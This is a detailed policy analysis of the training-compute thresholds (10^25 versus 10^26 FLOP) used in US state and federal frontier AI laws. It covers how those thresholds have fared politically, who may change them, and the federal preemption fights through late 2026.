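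The draft probably includes both tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that it represents the framework's proposals, and Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", as thezvi reports. But Cimino also said the draft left some ideas out and took its definition of catastrophic harm directly from California law. Anthropic may also have taken California's compute definition, which would make the threshold 10^26.

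Compute was not a major issue when the draft leaked. Critics quoted by thezvi attacked its weak enforcement and its limits on state law. None of the four main criticisms Cimino replied to was about the number of operations. The one about "risk thresholds" referred to the draft's standard of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### Sacks's objection

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and the government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain. Knowing whether the law covered it would matter far more to a company under rules like these than under SB 53's publication requirements.

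David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, responded the same day. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the leading models were at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed 10^25 threshold. He argued that smaller companies and independent developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could easily absorb.

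EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its article does not identify the text Sacks was criticising or mention a money test. He may have been objecting to the June framework, the leaked draft or the general idea of a 10^25 rule.

His ratio depends on the unconfirmed figure of 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute was about 50 times the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is far below the frontier in either case.

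Whether it would burden small developers depends on the money test. If the price of computing has fallen as assumed above, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million at the end of 2026, including Clark's allowance for failures. Many start-ups could afford that. Under a rule based on compute alone, each of them would have the same duties as OpenAI, and Sacks would be right about the burden on small developers.

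Anthropic's framework would not cover a start-up that trained this model, earned $3 million a year and spent $30 million a year. The rules would apply only if its AI research budget grew more than 33-fold or its AI revenue grew more than 160-fold. The framework's financial thresholds therefore address most of the objection as EconoTimes reports it.

Sacks had made a broader version of the charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to its own advantage, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. That charge is hard to reconcile with a rule that would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals but exempt small companies. It would be fairer if lawmakers adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and then removed the money test.

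### Is 10^25 a better threshold?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that developers now need less compute to reach the same capability. With the doubling every nine months cited during the SB 1047 debate, the 37 months from October 2023 to November 2026 reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 17:

10^26 ÷ 2^(37 ÷ 9) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

On this estimate, a threshold meant to identify the same level of capability as the executive order's should now be slightly below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, puts the threshold anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the top of that range is much closer to Anthropic's number than to the FRONTIER Act's.

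A lower threshold would also cover more of the large companies' models. The central estimate of GPT-5's training compute is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so only the lower threshold would cover it.

A 10^25 threshold would also be easier for outsiders to apply. The error band around Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 includes 10^26 but is entirely above 10^25. People would have less reason to argue about reinforcement learning or discarded runs, since the largest models would be above the threshold on almost any method of counting. Companies that sell models in Europe already have to know whether they have passed 10^25.

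However, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP used less compute than GPT-4 did in 2023. If new dangers appear first in the largest models, evaluators could waste time on models that the public has used for years. Anthropic's framework limits the extra work by requiring a new system card only when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier covered models or has materially weaker safeguards. The risk reports it requires every six months would still have to address all the models a developer offers to the public.

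A second disadvantage is that the lower number could cover established companies that are far from the frontier. For example, a software company that earns $600 million a year from AI features and trains one model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $7.5 million, would meet both of Anthropic's tests. It would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, because it has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The company is not a struggling start-up, but Sacks's point about less capable systems applies to it.

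Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss some strong, efficiently trained models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 on Epoch AI's central estimates. New York's original distillation clause was meant to cover small models made from large ones. A lower general threshold would cover those models only if their own training used enough compute.

The case for a 10^25 FLOP threshold is stronger if it is combined with a financial test like Anthropic's. The lower threshold would then add a few wealthy companies and a good number of important models, at modest cost. Without the financial test, it would also cover developers whose whole training budget might be smaller than the cost of complying.

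### What the compute test still does

When a law also uses revenue and spending to determine which AI laboratories it covers, the compute test matters less. A company that spends $10 billion on general-purpose models in three years will almost certainly have passed 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size costs roughly $50 million, so $10 billion would pay for about 200 runs.

But companies can meet the money tests without developing large models. A carmaker might earn $150 billion and spend $2 billion on driving software over three years, and a software company might earn $800 million a year by selling products built on another company's model. The compute test and the definition of a foundation model exclude such companies from frontier AI laws.

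The compute threshold also decides which of a covered company's models the duties apply to. The FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework for each frontier model, and its definition of a model weight refers only to frontier models. The theft of weights from a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore not be a critical safety incident under the bill, even if the developer were very large. A revenue or spending test can't close that gap, because the developer's revenue and spending are the same whichever model is stolen, so the compute threshold has to be low enough to include the models that matter.

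The compute test can apply to a new laboratory before the revenue and spending tests do, because a company in its first year may have little past revenue or spending. If it starts training a model above 10^26 FLOP that year, it immediately becomes a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act and must report incidents from the start.

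## Why some of these thresholds lasted and others did not

Three state laws that use the 10^26 threshold have survived so far. Two federal measures took effect and then ended, and two state bills never became law. The newest surviving law is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the California and New York laws do.

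Utah's HB 286, the less famous of the two failed bills, would have applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more would have had the most obligations. The bill's author was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in that chamber, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

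The main threat to the surviving laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

| Measure | Legal form | Life | What ended or threatens it | Had a known model passed 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | presidential order | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | revocation by the next president | none released, but Grok 3 had probably passed it in training |
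| SB 1047, California | state bill | never in force | governor's veto, September 2024 | no |
| AI Diffusion Framework | federal agency rule | 13 January to 13 May 2025 | the next administration's decision not to enforce it | yes, from February 2025 |
| SB 53, California | state statute | in force since 1 January 2026 | preemption | yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | state statute | takes effect 1 January 2027 | preemption | yes |
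| SB 315, Illinois | state statute | signed 6 July 2026 | preemption | yes |
| HB 286, Utah | state bill | never in force | White House opposition, February 2026 | yes |
| FRONTIER Act | federal bill | pending | the end of this Congress, or a veto | yes |

The surviving laws are still new, and they have lasted only in the sense that nobody has removed them yet. Biden's order lasted 448 days, and SB 53 will not have been in force that long until late March 2027.

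### Executive actions and statutes

A president alone can revoke a predecessor's executive order, while repealing a state statute normally takes both houses of the legislature and the governor. This fits the table, where both measures that took effect and then ended were executive actions. Trump withdrew the order with a signature. The Framework was a published regulation, which an agency is supposed to repeal by issuing another one, but the Commerce Department ended it in practice by telling officials not to enforce it.

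Every executive action in the table was federal, and every statute is a state law. The federal government changed parties in January 2025, but the governors who signed the laws in California, New York and Illinois were still in office in early December 2026. So the statutes may have survived because they were statutes, or because nobody with the power to repeal them wanted to. A better test would be a state where opponents of the law win both the governorship and the legislature. California's governor changes in January 2027, but the new governor, Xavier Becerra, is a Democrat like Newsom.

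Statutes can also change quickly when the governor and legislature agree. New York rewrote the RAISE Act about three months after Governor Hochul signed it, dropping the cost and distillation tests but keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Statutes are hard to pass as well as to repeal, and SB 1047 and HB 286 never became law.

### Companies objected before the duties applied to them

Of the California bills, SB 1047 faced the hardest fight, in 2024, when nobody could point to a released model that it would cover. By the time SB 53 passed, at least two models were above the threshold, and Anthropic supported the bill. One might have expected more opposition once real companies had passed the threshold.

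Illinois is another counterexample. According to Mondaq, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

The best example is the Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department dropped two days before companies had to start complying. But most of the rule concerned chip exports, so the timing of its withdrawal is weak evidence of how developers felt about the 10^26 threshold for model weights.

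A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Companies plan training runs well in advance, and in 2024 the largest developers could expect to pass 10^26 FLOP within a year or so. They therefore had reason to oppose SB 1047 before it covered any of their models. In this version, a company's opposition depends on how much it expects the duties to cost, whether or not it has passed the threshold, and that cost depends mostly on what the duties require.

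### Light duties and heavy ones

SB 1047 and SB 53 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They had the same author and compute threshold, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 could have forced a developer to withhold a model, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information. As CSIS notes, SB 1047 also placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers.

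The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 also added a revenue test and followed a report from experts Newsom had chosen. Either could have helped win his signature. Still, the lighter duties probably mattered a good deal, because Newsom specifically objected to strict standards for large models in his veto message.

The pattern does not hold outside California. Biden's order had some of the lightest duties, requiring companies only to report information, but Trump revoked it. HB 286's requirements for large developers were roughly those of SB 53, including a published safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. It also required a child protection plan for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee passed the bill without dissent before the White House intervened.

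Supporters of California's SB 53 gave up independent audits to meet opponents' concerns, but less than a year later Illinois enacted annual third-party audits. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and met almost no opposition in the Senate.

Heavier duties on AI developers have probably become more politically acceptable since 2025. After a series of cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026, Newsom asked a panel of experts for ways to strengthen California's rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the result, which includes mandatory independent testing and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down but did not let the state order a shutdown. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation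 and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If the legislature agrees, California will have adopted some of the heavy duties it rejected in 2024.

A fourth explanation is the Trump administration, which revoked the order, abandoned the Framework and opposed HB 286. This accounts for three of the four failures, all except SB 1047, regardless of how heavy the duties were. It works best together with the first explanation, because the administration could cancel federal executive actions directly and could help to stop a bill in a Republican state, but had no direct way to repeal a law in a Democratic one.

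These eight measures are not enough to establish why some thresholds lasted and others did not. They include no federal statute and no state statute that later faced a hostile state government. The three state laws are also not really independent cases, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California.

### Who may change the number

A fixed threshold needs adjusting as models and training methods change. Most of these texts included a procedure for adjusting it, but nobody has yet used one to change the 10^26 figure.

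| Text | Who may change the compute threshold | Direction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | the Secretary of Commerce | not limited | the September 2024 proposal kept 10^26 |
| SB 1047 | a state agency, by regulation | not limited | the veto came first |
| SB 53, earlier text | the Attorney General, by regulation | not limited | the authors removed this power in September 2025 |
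| SB 53, as signed | the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | not limited | first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | an Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | upward only | the bill is pending |

The 2023 order gave the Secretary of Commerce the broadest power to change the threshold, since 10^26 FLOP applied only until the Secretary set other conditions. The Commerce Department never finished the rule it proposed in September 2024, so 10^26 remained the threshold until the order was revoked.

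SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a board would have had to approve them. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, if the agency missed the deadline, the definition in the statute, including its 10^26 threshold, would have stayed in force until a regulation replaced it.

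An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, so that the law kept up with the technology, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The analysis lists the removal of this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now assesses recent developments each year and recommends whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

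This arrangement is much weaker because the legislature can ignore the advice. To change the number, lawmakers have to pass another bill and the governor has to sign it, which reopens the whole law to lobbying. The removal suggests that SB 53's opponents cared about who could change the threshold, even though the parts of their letter that the committee printed did not ask for a different number.

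No draft of the first recommendations appears to be public as of early December 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals from Newsom's panel, including shorter deadlines for incident reports, state licensing of auditors and limits on the use of AI to design AI, but it lists no new compute threshold. One proposal would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, but that figure would not show whether a model's training compute had passed 10^26 FLOP.

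### A power that can only raise the threshold

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only to "increase" them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with reasons. A change cannot take effect until 180 days after the final regulation is published.

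The power runs in the wrong direction for algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the bill had become law when its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and suppose 10^26 FLOP was then the right level. At the rate cited in the SB 1047 debate, better methods are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. By the first review two years later, the same capability would need only:

10^26 ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

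To keep covering models of the same capability in 2028 as in 2026, the Under Secretary would have to lower the threshold to roughly a sixth of its original value, which the bill does not allow. Epoch AI's wider range for algorithmic progress puts the equivalent 2028 threshold between about 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would be outside the law, even though it would be about as capable as one trained in 2026 with 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Grok 4 used.

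The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will best include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. An official who followed these instructions could conclude that smaller models had become dangerous, yet have no power to act on that finding. At most, the official could warn Congress in the published review.

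An increase could also prove to be a mistake. For example, tests in 2028 might show that models trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP are harmless, leading the Under Secretary to raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26. If someone found a training method a year later that made a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model dangerous, that model would fall below the new threshold. The Under Secretary might be able to repeal the increase, although section 3(f) does not mention this. Only Congress could lower the threshold below 10^26.

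The limit is defensible for two reasons. It stops an agency from extending its authority to smaller companies without asking Congress. It also deals with falling hardware prices, which matter because the bill's lowest tier has no revenue or spending test. If a 10^26 run costs about $50 million at the end of 2026 and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the same run will cost about $30 million two years later. More small companies could then afford one, and the Under Secretary could exempt them only by raising the threshold.

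Heim and Koessler give two reasons for moving a threshold: evidence that the models above it are harmless, and better algorithms. The FRONTIER Act lets an official act on the first but not the second. If the worry is that an agency will expand its own reach, it would be safer to allow changes in both directions and require congressional approval to lower the threshold.

### Attempts to displace the state laws

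The first attempt at preemption came before any state had a 10^26 law in force. Congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, and SB 53 was still in committee. If the moratorium had survived, it might have kept both laws from taking effect.

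Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI regulation in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they would try to add the ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, and Trump urged them to do so, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

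Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied part of a federal broadband grant programme to any state whose AI laws the government considered "onerous". It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws and required it to flag those that distorted the "truthful outputs" of AI models, burdened interstate commerce or raised constitutional concerns. By May 2026 the task force existed but the Commerce Department's evaluation had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

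The order could not repeal a state law by itself. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made this point when the order came out. But after xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's law concerned risky uses of AI and had no compute threshold, but the case shows that a state may retreat from a statute under legal threat, which weakens the idea that statutes are safe.

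Three states with similar laws are also harder to discourage than one. According to Mondaq, all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based. If California repealed SB 53, a large developer would still have duties under the New York and Illinois laws.

Only Congress could override all three at once. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left them free to regulate what happens from deployment onwards (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose it. They expected technology companies to use the provision to challenge state laws in court.

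In July the FRONTIER Act replaced this with a narrower clause, which would prohibit "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause seems meant to cover existing laws too, although the word "new" could be read as sparing them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets.

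Such a clause would have ended the state laws' main duties but kept the 10^26 threshold, because the federal bill uses the same number. The greater risk came from combining the clause with the Under Secretary's power to raise the federal threshold but not lower it. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 FLOP, a developer whose model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have no federal frontier duties, and the states probably could not impose their own in those three areas. The developer could then have fewer obligations than it had under SB 53.

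According to Baker Botts, the draft federal bill Anthropic was offering to lawmakers in October would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

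On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Also on 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced a rival proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

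A federal floor would close the gap described above. If the federal threshold rose to 10^27 FLOP, SB 53 would presumably count as more protective for models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, so its duties would still apply to them. States could also adopt a lower threshold when Congress or the Commerce Department was slow to act.

"More protective" is harder to define when laws differ in several ways. Suppose a state applies transparency duties from 10^25 FLOP but requires no audits. Its law would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act but require less of each large developer. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. If it compared them one duty at a time, the state's lower threshold might survive alongside the federal audit requirement.

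Trump can also veto any bill the new Congress passes, and his administration still prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, up to 31 more than the Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate.

The administration wants to displace state laws but can no longer do so through Congress without Democratic votes. The most likely result for the next two years is therefore that neither side gets its federal law and the three state thresholds remain. More state thresholds may follow. Fiefia, who has since won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

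### Whether opponents attacked the number itself

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 criticized its compute threshold. The industry coalition against the bill expected the number to go out of date quickly. Newsom's objection was more fundamental, because changing the number would not have resolved it.

Later opposition has mostly been about things other than the thresholds. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other directives, and there is no sign that the order's compute threshold was the reason. His December 2025 order criticises state laws for their burdens and their effects on model outputs. The White House called HB 286 "an unfixable bill" in the one sentence of its letter that news reports quote. Legislators could easily have changed the threshold, so the White House probably objected to having any state law on this subject.

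Industry's main argument for preemption is that companies can't cope with different rules in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. At a panel in December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, raised the concern that states might define AI products differently. Frontier laws are a poor example of that problem, because California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by 10^26 operations. The three laws impose different duties, notably on audits, but the shared threshold probably helps them politically because a company can count its operations once for all three states.

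In November 2026, David Sacks made the clearest recent attack on a compute threshold, which was set at 10^25 FLOP. The rules Anthropic was proposing at the time, like SB 1047, could have kept a model off the market. SB 53 can't do that, and its threshold drew much less criticism. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence, but companies have more reason to care about a threshold when crossing it could keep their product off the market.

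The Trump administration does not rely on the 10^26 FLOP threshold in its own work. Mondaq reports that a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" without specifying a training compute threshold. The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the scheme covers.
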